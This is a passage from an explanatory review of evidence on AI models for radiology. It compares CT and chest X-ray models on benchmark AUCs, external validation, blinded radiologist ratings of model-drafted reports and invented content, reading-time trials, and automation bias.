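| Pillar-0 | Classifier trained on the 18 findings | 0.54 |
| ClinFusion-8B | Text | 0.44 |
| CT-CLIP | Matching scans with sentences | 0.40 |
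| Merlin | Matching scans with sentences | 0.36 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Text | 0.30 |

The figures for VoxelFM and Pillar-0 come from other papers, which used a slightly larger version of the same test set. Nvidia's researchers ran the remaining tests themselves, which could favour their own model, though MedGemma scored a little higher in their tests than the 0.24 to 0.27 its developers reported. Merlin was trained on abdominal scans, so chest scans are a hard test for it.

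NV-Reason-CT clearly beats the other models that answer in text, but its AUC of 0.871 is barely higher than the 0.870 of VoxelFM, a plain classifier whose encoder learned from images without any text. On this evidence, the language model adds explanations and the ability to answer questions, but it doesn't rank patients any better.

Independent tests sometimes differ from developers' own results, and a ranking of CT models on one collection of scans may not hold on another. Blankemeier and colleagues, who developed Merlin, found that with an added classifier it equalled CT-FM, a rival CT encoder, on chest scans from an outside hospital. On the CT-RATE collection, *nnFoundation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.766 for Merlin and 0.826 for CT-FM, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. On a separate liver task, it reports an AUC of 0.557 for Merlin, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.648, which includes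 chance (0.5).

### Results at other hospitals

The clearest external validation for chest CT uses RAD-ChestCT, a public set of 3,630 scans that these systems were not trained on. Myronenko and colleagues report results for both this set and CT-RATE, which all four systems in the table below were trained on.

| System | AUC on CT-RATE | AUC on RAD-ChestCT |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.871 | 0.796 |
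| Pillar-0 with a trained classifier | 0.861 | 0.796 |
| COLIPRI with a trained classifier | 0.862 | 0.766 |
| CT-SSG, a classifier | 0.836 | 0.746 |

Every system's score fell by 6 to 10 points. The labels may account for part of the drop, because RAD-ChestCT covers 16 findings instead of 18 and different software extracted them from the reports. The drop is still large enough that a hospital should not expect to get the published CT-RATE scores on its own scans. CT-CHAT's problem was missed findings; its reports on RAD-ChestCT mentioned only 17% of those present, while NV-Reason-CT's mentioned 49%.

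Pillar-0 has had the broadest test. Agrawal and colleagues had radiologists list 366 findings, then used a language model to extract them from the original reports. For each finding, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. On scans from its own hospital, the University of California, San Francisco, Pillar-0 had an average AUC of 0.864 for the abdomen and pelvis, 0.880 for the chest and 0.901 for the head. MedGemma, the runner-up, had 0.779, 0.802 and 0.802. This comparison tested MedGemma's image encoder with added classifiers, not the answers it would give a doctor in a chat. On Stanford's abdominal scans, Pillar-0 had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.806 for Merlin, which was trained on Stanford data, and 0.726 for MedGemma.

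Averages over hundreds of findings can hide poor performance on individual ones. Myronenko and colleagues tested NV-Reason-CT on patients of the US National Institutes of Health who were not in its training data, using equal numbers of scans with and without each finding. Its F1 was 0.92 for fluid around the lungs but 0.28 for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. With 43 positive scans, an F1 of 0.28 works out at seven clots found and 36 missed, with no false alarms. Most of the model's chest training data came from CT-RATE, whose scans do not use contrast dye, and clots in the lungs are normally visible only with it. The average F1 was 0.63 for the chest and 0.58 for the abdomen, below the 0.667 that answering "yes" every time would score. But the average AUCs were 0.81 and 0.76, so, like GPT-5.4 on chest X-rays, the model ranked scans reasonably well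 and answered "no" too often.

### Were radiologists tested on the same CT scans?

Studies of CT and ultrasound mostly haven't shown that models read scans as well as radiologists. Merlin, Pillar-0 and NV-Reason-CT were compared with other models, and the correct answers came largely from radiologists' reports, so no model could outscore the radiologists who wrote them. The tests also didn't score a second radiologist on the same scans.

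Myronenko and colleagues at Nvidia recruited two US certified radiologists, each with more than ten years of practice, and gave them ten CT scans. The radiologists read each scan without help, took a short break, and then reviewed it again with NV-Reason-CT's explanation and draft report. They rated the correctness of the model's key observations at 4.75 out of 5. Their reported time fell from 26 minutes to 13, which the researchers describe as associated with the model's help. But the radiologists had already seen each scan once, so the second reading would probably have been faster even without the draft. They gave only 2.6 out of 5 to the statement that the model had spotted something they missed. The study did not score the radiologists' accuracy or the model's against a reference standard, and two readers and ten cases would have been too few to show whether the model reads scans as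 well as radiologists.

Agrawal and colleagues adapted Pillar-0 to estimate a person's future risk of lung cancer from a screening CT scan. Radiologists cannot do this by eye, so there is no human performance to match. They scored the model with the concordance index, which works much like an AUC for the order in which patients develop a disease. It scored 0.869 at a hospital in Boston, against 0.810 for an earlier system built for the same purpose, and 0.834 against 0.815 at one in Taiwan. Good results on this task are weak evidence that a model can write up a scan of a patient with stomach pain.

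### Ultrasound depends on the operator

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. The operator moves and tilts the probe, adjusts the depth and brightness, and freezes the picture when something looks important. A ten-minute examination at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames, of which the operator might save 20. Each saved image therefore reflects the operator's judgement about where to look and from which angle. Saved images often also have measurement marks at the edges of a lump, which show a model where the lump is and how large the operator thought it was.

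Describing a still ultrasound image, interpreting a video clip and performing a live scan are different tasks. In a clip, the model has to find the useful frames, as it does with a full CT stack, but the operator has already chosen where to point the probe. In a live scan, somebody must also notice when a shadow hides part of the organ and move the probe to see behind it. Naming a lump correctly on a good still doesn't test that skill, and a model can't identify a lump the operator never imaged.

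Some of the broadest tests of radiology models leave out ultrasound. Wu and colleagues excluded cases that had only ultrasound images. *RadImageNet-VQA* uses only the CT and MRI images from a collection that also includes ultrasound. Pillar-0's test covers 366 findings on CT and breast MRI. The gap starts in the training data. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed image models trained only on radiology scans and found that the data came mainly from brain MRI, chest and abdominal CT, and chest X-rays.

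The evidence is strongest for X-rays, where several studies gave the same films to models and radiologists, some using CT to confirm the diagnosis. For CT, developers have tested models on tens of thousands of scans, including scans from other hospitals, but mostly against labels taken from reports, without having radiologists read the same scans. Ultrasound has the weakest evidence. CT results can't substitute for ultrasound results, because a CT scan covers the whole region whoever operates the scanner, while what an ultrasound image shows depends on the operator. A claim that a model matches radiologists on ultrasound needs its own reader study, with the organ, the type of image and the source of the diagnosis stated.

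### Reading a score on thyroid or breast ultrasound

Thyroid and breast lumps are natural subjects for such studies because radiologists sort them into standard risk categories. For the thyroid, the American College of Radiology's TI-RADS system gives points for a nodule's composition, brightness, shape, edges and bright spots. A solid nodule (2 points) that is darker than the surrounding gland (2 points) has 4 points and falls in category 4, for which the system recommends a biopsy if the nodule measures at least 1.5 cm. If the nodule is also taller than it is wide, it gets another 3 points and moves to category 5, where the threshold is 1 cm. If such a nodule measures 1.2 cm, the biopsy recommendation depends on a judgement about its shape, which in turn depends on how the operator held the probe.

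BI-RADS does a similar job for the breast. Category 3 means a cancer risk of no more than 2% and usually leads to a follow-up scan. Category 4 covers risks from above 2% to just under 95% and leads to a biopsy, as does category 5. A simple agreement rate counts all mismatches equally, but confusing categories 3 and 4 changes a patient's care far more than confusing 4 and 5. A study should therefore report how often the model and the radiologists would have sent the same patient for a biopsy. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model assigns the same categories as the radiologists, including their mistakes.

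Biopsy results are a better reference standard, but doctors mostly biopsy lumps that a radiologist has already called suspicious. Suppose that 1,000 thyroid nodules include 50 cancers, and that radiologists send 200 nodules for biopsy, 45 of them cancers. Across all 1,000 nodules, the radiologists have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84%. If a study includes only the 200 biopsied nodules, they have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because they called all of them suspicious.

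Suppose a model flags 40 of the 45 cancers in that group and correctly clears 60 of the 155 harmless nodules. Its balanced accuracy would be 64%, compared with 50% for the radiologists, even though it missed five cancers they caught. A fair comparison would have new radiologists read the images without knowing the original decisions. It would also include nodules that nobody biopsied, with follow-up scans to confirm they were harmless.

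## Are model-written reports as good as radiologists' reports?

Automatic scores are a poor measure of a drafted report's quality, so in the more useful studies radiologists look at the image and judge the draft without being told whether a person or a model wrote it. Nearly all of these studies use chest X-rays.

### How radiologists judge a draft

In a preference study, radiologists compare several reports on the same film and choose the best or rank them. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* describes a 2025 study in which four radiologists ranked reports written by a radiology-specific model, GPT-4 with vision and the original radiologists. The radiology-specific model's report most often came first (60.0%), the radiologist's report second (54.7%) and GPT-4's last (73.6%). Because a ranking only compares the reports with each other, even the top-ranked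 report may be too inaccurate to use.

Acceptability studies measure whether a reader would sign the report, and the result depends on how much editing the rules allow. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study in Seoul in which Hwang and colleagues had seven thoracic radiologists judge reports by KARA-CXR, a model that the South Korean company Soombit.ai trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. The judges accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists'. When the rules allowed no revision, the model did worse than the radiologists. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), which gives the same 88.4%, adds that the model's reports were more sensitive and less specific than the radiologists' for abnormalities that need follow-up. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did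 not think the model's reports reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

The stricter rule matters if drafts are meant to save work. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, says in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI and Chest X-Rays* that revising a report can be at least as burdensome as writing one.

The third method is to count errors. A common scale is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology designed for radiologists to check each other's work. A score of 1 means the judge agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that should not have happened. The letter "a" is added if the miss makes no difference to the patient and "b" if it does, so 3b is the worst score.

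Researchers usually count hallucinations separately from other errors and define them narrowly. Hong defines a hallucination as a mention of something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never took place. Reporting a collapsed lung in a healthy patient is instead a detection error, so a report with no hallucinations can still describe a disease the patient doesn't have.

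These methods can favour different drafts of the same report. Suppose a film shows a small collapsed lung. Draft P is clear and well organised but misses the collapse. Draft Q reports it but adds that it is "unchanged since the previous film", although no previous film exists. Counting clinically significant misses would favour Q, counting hallucinations would favour P, and a judge who allows no edits would reject both. Most radiologists would presumably prefer Q because it mentions the collapse, but its false reassurance could also delay treatment.

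### Five models on the same emergency X-rays

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* applied several of these measures to the same reports. The researchers used chest X-rays from 478 patients who came to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or breathing symptoms and had a CT scan the same day. Five models wrote a report on each X-ray. Three thoracic radiologists, one to four years past their fellowships, rated those reports and the original ones without knowing which source each came from, for a total of 1,434 ratings per source.

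| Share of ratings | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as is or with minor edits | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Acceptable as is | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Unacceptable, clinically significant miss (3b) | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| Any clinically significant miss (2b or 3b) | 30.3% | 20.3% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 57.1% |
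| Invented content | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Good or excellent clarity | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

AIRead, another Soombit.ai product, led the other models on everything except clarity. The order of the rest depends on the measure. Alibaba's Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports, but raters marked an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 43.0% of their ratings of it. MedGemma's reports were the least clear but the second most acceptable. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 invented content more often than MedVersa and did slightly worse on the strict acceptability rule, but slightly better on the looser one. A company could report only the measure on which its model does best, and the number would be accurate but unrepresentative.

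One patient, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, had a large collapse of the right lung. Lingshu's report omitted it. MedVersa's report described it correctly but also mentioned a communication with a physician that had not happened. MedGemma's report identified the collapse too, but listed a mass, infection and fluid as possible explanations for what was lung tissue compressed by the collapse.

AIRead's result is the strongest evidence that a model can draft chest X-ray reports at least as well as working radiologists, because blinded specialists compared their reports on the same patients and the model came out about ten points ahead. The result still calls for caution because Soombit.ai appears among the authors' affiliations, all the patients came from one hospital, and blinding was probably incomplete. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, AIRead's ten and MedGemma's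 275, so judges would soon learn to tell them apart.

Trainees wrote most of the original reports from before March 2024. After that, certified radiologists read the emergency department's films because trainees were on strike nationwide. "Better than radiologists' reports" therefore means better than the short reports that one emergency department produced in normal working conditions, many of them by doctors who had not finished their training. The comparison doesn't show that AIRead would write better reports than a thoracic specialist who had time to write a full one.

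### Four systems on 212 chest X-rays

Hong, Song and colleagues published another comparison, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in March 2026. It tested the systems Harrison.Rad 1, Gemini 2.5, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, and radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Seoul National University Hospital took part. Mall and colleagues, at Harrison.ai, summarise its findings on preferences and invented content.

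| System | Reports with invented content | Equivalent number of films, out of 212 | How often readers preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 5.7% | 12 | 39.2% to 66.5%, the most for every reader |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10.8% | 23 | 5.7% to 9.4%, the least |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.3% | 41 | In between |
| MedRAX | 53.8% | 114 | In between |

Readers liked Gemini 2.5's reports least, even though it had the second-lowest rate of invented content. They preferred MedRAX's reports more often, although more than half contained something invented. Either the readers cared more about other things, such as whether the report found the disease, or they could not easily spot the inventions while choosing a favourite. A buyer who looked only at preferences would miss how often MedRAX invents content.

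The readers also differed in how often they chose Harrison.Rad 1's report, from about 83 films to about 141. If the four systems had been equally good, each would have been chosen on about 53. Every reader chose Harrison.Rad 1 most often, so its first place is solid. The gap between Harrison.Rad 1 and Gemini in invented content is less certain, because it amounts to 11 films and could just about be due to chance. The gaps between these two systems and MedRAX are too large to be due to chance. MAIRA-2's 19.3% is close to the 17.4% in the Seoul emergency study, which suggests that its rate is fairly stable across studies.

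Acceptance also varied by reader. Seah, Harrison.ai's chief medical and AI officer, writes in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* that radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports, against 16% to 57% for the other systems. The 75.5% figure comes from the most generous reader. Before her paper came out, Hong told the Radiological Society of North America that acceptability across four models ran from 28% to 67%. That range probably describes the same study with the readers averaged, in which case about two-thirds is a fairer figure for Harrison.Rad 1 than three-quarters.

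This study ranks AI systems against each other. It is evidence that a radiology-specific model drafted better reports than a general-purpose model from 2025, but not that any of the systems writes reports as well as a radiologist.

### Why normal films decide the headline

Google's Flamingo-CXR was an early model to be evaluated by a large panel of radiologists. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2024), Tanno, Barrett and colleagues asked board-certified radiologists to compare its reports with the originals. At least half of the panel found the model's report equivalent or preferable for 56.1% of intensive-care X-rays and 77.7% of X-rays of other inpatients and outpatients. Among X-rays in the second group that showed no relevant abnormality, the figure was 94%.

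The same paper shows that model-written reports can have a high preference rate and still contain many errors. In the inpatient and outpatient group, 24.8% of cases had a clinically significant error in both reports, 22.8% had one only in the model's report and 14.0% only in the clinician's. In total, the model made a significant error in 47.6% of cases and the clinicians in 38.8%. The cases rated "equivalent" included ones where both reports were wrong.

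MedVersa, a more recent system from Harvard University, was trained on more than 13 million annotated examples covering 11 tasks, according to Zhou, Adithan and colleagues' *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (2024). Most of the examples are X-rays, and the rest include CT scans and close-up images of skin lesions. A central language model either answers a request itself or passes it to image modules that can, for example, outline an organ. The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 reported that MedVersa's X-ray reports were comparable to radiologists' in 64% of cases, and in 91% of normal cases.

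The overall figure is an average of the rate on normal films and the rate on abnormal ones, so it moves with the mix. If w is the share of normal films and a the rate on abnormal films, then

91% × w + a × (1 − w) = 64%.

| Normal films in the test | Rate on abnormal films that gives 64% overall |
|---|---|
| 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 60% | 24% |

If the middle row is right, the same model would have a headline rate of 80% in a clinic where eight films in ten are normal, and 42% in an intensive-care unit where only one in ten is. The rate on abnormal films matters most to patients who are ill, but headline figures usually omit it.

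Normal films are also the easiest to report. In a test with 60% normal films, a program that printed "The heart and lungs appear normal" for every patient would score about 60%, four points below MedVersa's overall figure. Such tests should include normal films but report their results separately.

MedGemma's developers reported results for normal and abnormal studies separately. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026), experts rated MedGemma's reports as equal or superior to the originals in 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. They also judged that 81% of its reports would lead to the same or a better clinical decision. This figure is higher than the other two because a report can be worse than the original without changing what the doctor does next. It is arguably more relevant to patients, but it relies on the experts' guesses about what another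 doctor would do.

MedVersa's 64% also matches, by coincidence, its 63.7% acceptability rating in the Seoul study, where two-thirds of the original reports described an abnormality. The 64% is how often its reports were comparable with a radiologist's, while the 63.7% is how often a judge would use them with at most minor edits. The radiologists in Seoul had an acceptability rating of 74.3%, almost 11 points higher than MedVersa's.

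### The Healthcare AI Challenge

In 2025 Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran a blinded vote at the college's annual meeting in Washington. Participants looked at chest X-rays, each with a report, and judged whether the report was clinically acceptable. According to Harrison.ai's August 2025 press release, *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*, 113 board-certified radiologists made 2,840 evaluations. They accepted 65.4% of the reports by the company's model, Harrison.Rad 1, and 79.6% of the reports by radiologists.

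The company called the results preliminary and "exceptional", and said that participants couldn't reliably tell which reports came from a model. This is limited evidence of quality, because fluent prose alone may make the reports hard to tell apart. The same readers also rejected the model's reports far more often than radiologists' reports. A year later, Mall and colleagues, writing for the same company, concluded more cautiously that the model approaches expert reporting but does not match it.

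The organisers' accounts describe the event but do not give these percentages. Health Imaging's *ACR partners to create AI foundational model assessment website* describes the general design, in which the website shows outputs without revealing whether a model or a radiologist produced them. Mass General Brigham's *Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge Launches* says that only verified healthcare professionals can take part in challenges that count towards the rankings, a looser condition than board certification. At the annual meeting, ACR members could rate reports on their phones or at a booth, and their state chapters competed for a trophy for the highest weighted participation. Pennsylvania won with 790 cases, the ACR reported. The ACR Bulletin gives a total of more than 3,000, so about a quarter of the judgements came from one state.

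None of this obviously favours the model over the radiologists, because the voters did not know whose report they were reading. But a contest for the most ratings rewards speed, and small findings are hard to see on a phone screen, so mistakes in any report were easier to overlook. If the model's reports contained more subtle errors than the radiologists', careful reading on proper monitors would have widened the gap.

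The 14-point gap is less certain than it would be with 2,840 independent ratings, because the ratings cover only 117 cases, with about 24 ratings each. Assuming half of the ratings were of model reports, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3 points if every rating were independent. If everyone who saw the same report gave the same verdict, there would be only 117 independent results and the margin would be about 16 points, large enough that there might be no gap. The true margin is somewhere in between. The radiologists probably wrote better reports, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

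### Radiologists' reports fail too

In each of these studies, the judges rejected some reports written by doctors. They accepted 89.2% of the doctors' reports in KARA-CXR's comparison group, 79.6% in the Healthcare AI Challenge and 74.3% in the Seoul emergency study. Under the Seoul study's strict rule, they accepted 43.5%.

Some of these rejections reflect real mistakes. In 13.9% of ratings in the Seoul study, the judge found a miss in the radiologist's report that was both unacceptable and important to the patient. Other rejections reflect the judge's preferences, since a judge who dislikes five-word reports can mark down a correct one for needing edits. The original radiologist also worked under time pressure in an emergency department, while the judges knew they were looking for errors.

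A model's reports therefore do not need a 100% acceptance rate to equal radiologists' reports. If radiologists' reports are accepted 80% of the time, a model at 65% trails them by 15 points. The same model can also match radiologists in one study and trail them in another because the human reports in the second study were better. KARA-CXR's 88.4% acceptance rate was close to the radiologists' rate in its own study. It was 14 points higher than the rate for the Seoul emergency reports, although that comparison is unsafe because the films and judges were different. A model's acceptance rate is hard to interpret unless the same judges also rated human reports on the same films.

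A fairer study would have new radiologists report the same films with the same time and information as the model, and have other radiologists judge both sets of reports. It would also show how much radiologists' reports vary, which can't be measured from a single original report per film.

### Earlier scans and the clinical question

The models in the Seoul study received one frontal X-ray per patient, without the referral or any earlier films. The researchers therefore left out 19 patients whose original report compared the X-ray with an earlier scan and two whose report relied heavily on clinical information. This made the comparison fairer and removed only about 4% of the otherwise eligible patients, but it also removed the cases in which a radiologist's extra information makes the most visible difference.

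Missing information probably also causes some of the invented content. Many real reports contain phrases such as "unchanged since the previous study", because the radiologist had the previous study open. A model trained on those reports may use the phrase even when it has no earlier film. In the Seoul study, references to comparison scans, lateral views and patient history all counted as hallucinations. Some of these are harmless, but "unchanged" can harm patients, because a doctor who reads that a lung nodule hasn't changed may cancel a follow-up scan that would have found a cancer.

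Developers can reduce the problem by removing such sentences from the training reports or by building models that accept earlier films. MedVersa and Harrison.Rad 1.5 both accept earlier films, and MedVersa's developers trained it to compare X-rays taken at different times. The Seoul study did not test MedVersa with earlier films, so its result is weak evidence of how good MedVersa's reports would be with them.

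What makes a report good depends on the clinical question. If a patient has just had a central line put in, the doctor needs to know where the tip lies and whether the needle has punctured the lung. A report that lists an enlarged heart and an old rib fracture but omits the line may be accurate and still useless. Judges who see only the film and the report don't know what the doctor asked, so they can't mark the report down for this omission or reward a radiologist who answered the question in a few words.

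## What happens when radiologists work with these models?

In most of the studies above, judges graded the model's unedited draft. In a hospital, a radiologist edits the draft and signs it, and the patient's doctor reads only the edited version. The radiologist may correct the draft's mistakes, overlook them, or delete something that was right.

The accuracy of the final report therefore depends on how often the model is right (m), how often the radiologist ends up right when the model was right (a), and how often the radiologist ends up right when the model was wrong (b):

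accuracy with the model = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Two invented models show what this means for a radiologist who is right on 88% of films without help.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on its own (m) | 90% | 80% |
| Radiologist right when the model is right (a) | 93% | 97% |
| Radiologist right when the model is wrong (b) | 30% | 70% |
| Radiologist working with the model | 86.7% | 91.6% |

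Suppose Model X is more accurate than Model Y, but a radiologist does worse with Model X than alone. Model X's mistakes might be hard to notice, such as a fluent report that leaves out a small nodule, while Model Y's might be crude enough to catch. Benchmarks and most reader studies measure only how accurate a model is on its own.

### A trial with trainees in three Chinese hospitals

Janus-Pro-CXR is a radiology model that researchers in Wuhan built from Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is small enough to run on a laptop. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 296 new patients with suspected chest disease at three hospitals.

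The researchers randomly assigned 20 trainees with one to three years of experience to two equal groups. One group edited the model's draft reports as needed, while the control group wrote reports as usual, without the model. One trainee from each group read each patient's X-ray, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the patient received a result. Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience judged the trainees' reports.

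| Measure | Trainees alone | Trainees with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score, based on RADPEER (higher is better) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Share of patients for whom most judges preferred this report | 45.7% | 54.3% |

Most judges preferred the unedited draft to the unaided trainee's report for only 30.4% of patients. Trainees who edited the drafts still wrote slightly better reports than those who wrote from scratch.

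The improvement is modest. The 95% interval for the 54.3% runs from about 49% to 60%, so the preference result alone could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the quality scores also fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented poor reports and did less to improve good ones.

The agreement score may be inflated for the group with drafts. The judges used signed reports as the reference standard, and senior radiologists signed those reports after reviewing the trainees' versions, so some of the model's wording or findings could have entered the reference. The main group of patients had no earlier chest X-rays, so the trial didn't test comparison with old films.

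There are two accounts of this work. The earlier one, *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes six radiologists and 297 patients in a study registered as NCT06874647, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chest X-Ray Image Diagnosis and Report Generation Dedicated Model Based on Deepseek* lists as observational. The published paper describes 20 trainees and 296 patients in a study registered as NCT07117266, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Application of Automated Interpretation System for Chest X-Ray Images* lists as interventional, meaning that the researchers assigned the treatment. The results are almost identical, and it is unclear whether these were two trials or two versions of one. The published confidence interval for the gain in quality (0.22 to 0.28) is much narrower than the earlier one (0.16 to 0.33), although the number of patients barely changed. The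 researchers probably counted each judge's rating as a separate result, which would make the finding look more precise than it is.

### Draft reports in daily use at Northwestern

The largest published study of AI-drafted radiology reports in clinical use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists who used the group's own model between November 2023 and April 2024. The model drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body, using the current film, one earlier film, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The draft appears in the usual reporting software within seconds.

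The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the model. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists selected the draft as a template, so they could have used it more often on simple films. The researchers matched the two sets by whether the film showed the chest or another body part, but that would not remove such a difference. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the results.

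Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half written with a model's draft, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) or text quality (p = 0.06). Huang and colleagues tested for a difference, not for non-inferiority, so they could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

They also counted addenda, the corrections radiologists add to signed reports, and found 16 before the model and 17 with it (about 0.13% and 0.14%). This is weak evidence that accuracy held up, because very few errors lead to an addendum. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for checking CT reports, puts discrepancies at 3–5% of routine readings. At that rate, the 11,980 reports would contain about 360 to 600 discrepancies, and 50 more might not produce an extra addendum.

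The radiologists edited the drafts before signing them. The words they changed, added or removed came to a median of 31% of the words in the draft for chest X-rays and 63% for other films. Some of these edits were probably a matter of style, but they show that the radiologists read the drafts closely enough to rewrite them.

The same model was also used to detect collapsed lungs, without alerting clinicians. From February to April 2024, software searched the model's draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for a collapse that was both urgent and unexpected. It flagged 78 X-rays, and radiologists had reported a collapse in 56 of them. By the study's stricter definition, 33 X-rays showed a collapse that should have triggered an alert, and the software caught 24 of them (73%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 85%). Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team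 after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large collapse went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

Nobody on the wards saw these alerts, so the study can't show whether they would have changed treatment. The reference standard was the radiologists' reports, so the figures leave out any collapse that both the radiologists and the model missed.

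### Aidoc's First Read

On 30 November 2026 the medical AI company Aidoc announced results from a study of First Read, which drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the study covered more than 20,000 cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones the original radiologist had written with First Read.

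| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc reports a 45% reduction in important discrepancies for CT and 31% for chest X-rays, or 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. The reviewers disagreed with 5.5% of CT reports and 6.1% of X-ray reports from radiologists working without First Read, slightly above *RADAR*'s figure of 3–5%. These radiologists do not look unusually careless, so a weak comparison group is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

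Chance is an unlikely explanation too. If the cases were split evenly between the two kinds of image and the two groups, the margin of error on each difference would be under one percentage point. How cases came to be in each group matters more. If reviewers objected to 2% of reports on easy cases and 8% on hard ones, with or without a draft, the rates could still be 4.4% without First Read and 2.4% with it, but only if 40% of the cases read without it were hard, compared with 7% of those read with it. An imbalance that large would be surprising in a planned study, but it could arise if radiologists chose when to use the software.

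The announcement calls the study preliminary, and it comes from the company that developed the product. First Read is still investigational, and Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had neither cleared nor approved it. The FDA has given it a "breakthrough" designation for four life-threatening findings, which speeds up review but is not a judgement that the product works. Aidoc says First Read shares its underlying architecture with the company's FDA-cleared abdominal CT triage tool, but moving urgent scans to the top of a list is a much narrower job than writing a report.

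### Reading time

Three studies measured how long reports took with and without a draft.

| Drafts | Readers | Time without a draft | Time with a draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-CXR, chest X-rays | 20 trainees | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | 18.3% |
| Northwestern's model, all X-rays | 12 radiologists for chest films, 15 for others | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% |
| Simulated drafts, chest CT | 3 radiologists | 573 s | 435 s | 24% |

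The CT figures come from *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with 20 scans in which GPT-4 wrote drafts to imitate those of a report-drafting system. All three studies found time savings, but the percentages alone don't show how uncertain each saving is. At Northwestern the saving was 29.4 seconds, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 51 seconds.

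The Chinese trial reported a saving of 27 seconds, but the researchers calculated the uncertainty from the number of patients, although they had randomised the trainees. Some trainees are faster than others. If their average times varied with a standard deviation of 25 seconds, two groups of ten would differ by more than 22 seconds in about one trial in 20, even if nobody had a draft. With three radiologists in each group, as in the earlier account, that threshold would be 40 seconds.

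Time saved per film does not translate directly into a shorter working day. Bai and colleagues multiply a saving of 27 seconds per film by 200 chest X-rays a day to get 90 minutes, but they didn't measure anyone's whole day or the time senior radiologists spent checking the reports. Huang and colleagues write that Northwestern saved over 63 hours during the study, which they equate to the difference between roughly 79 and 67 shifts. That difference of 12 eight-hour shifts is 96 hours, which fits the saving per film much better than 63 does.

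Software that only flags findings can even slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. Most such tools are single-task systems. A draft report, by contrast, replaces some of the radiologist's dictation.

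### Wrong advice accepted, right advice ignored

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested BI-RADS categories came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made some of them wrong on purpose.

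| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
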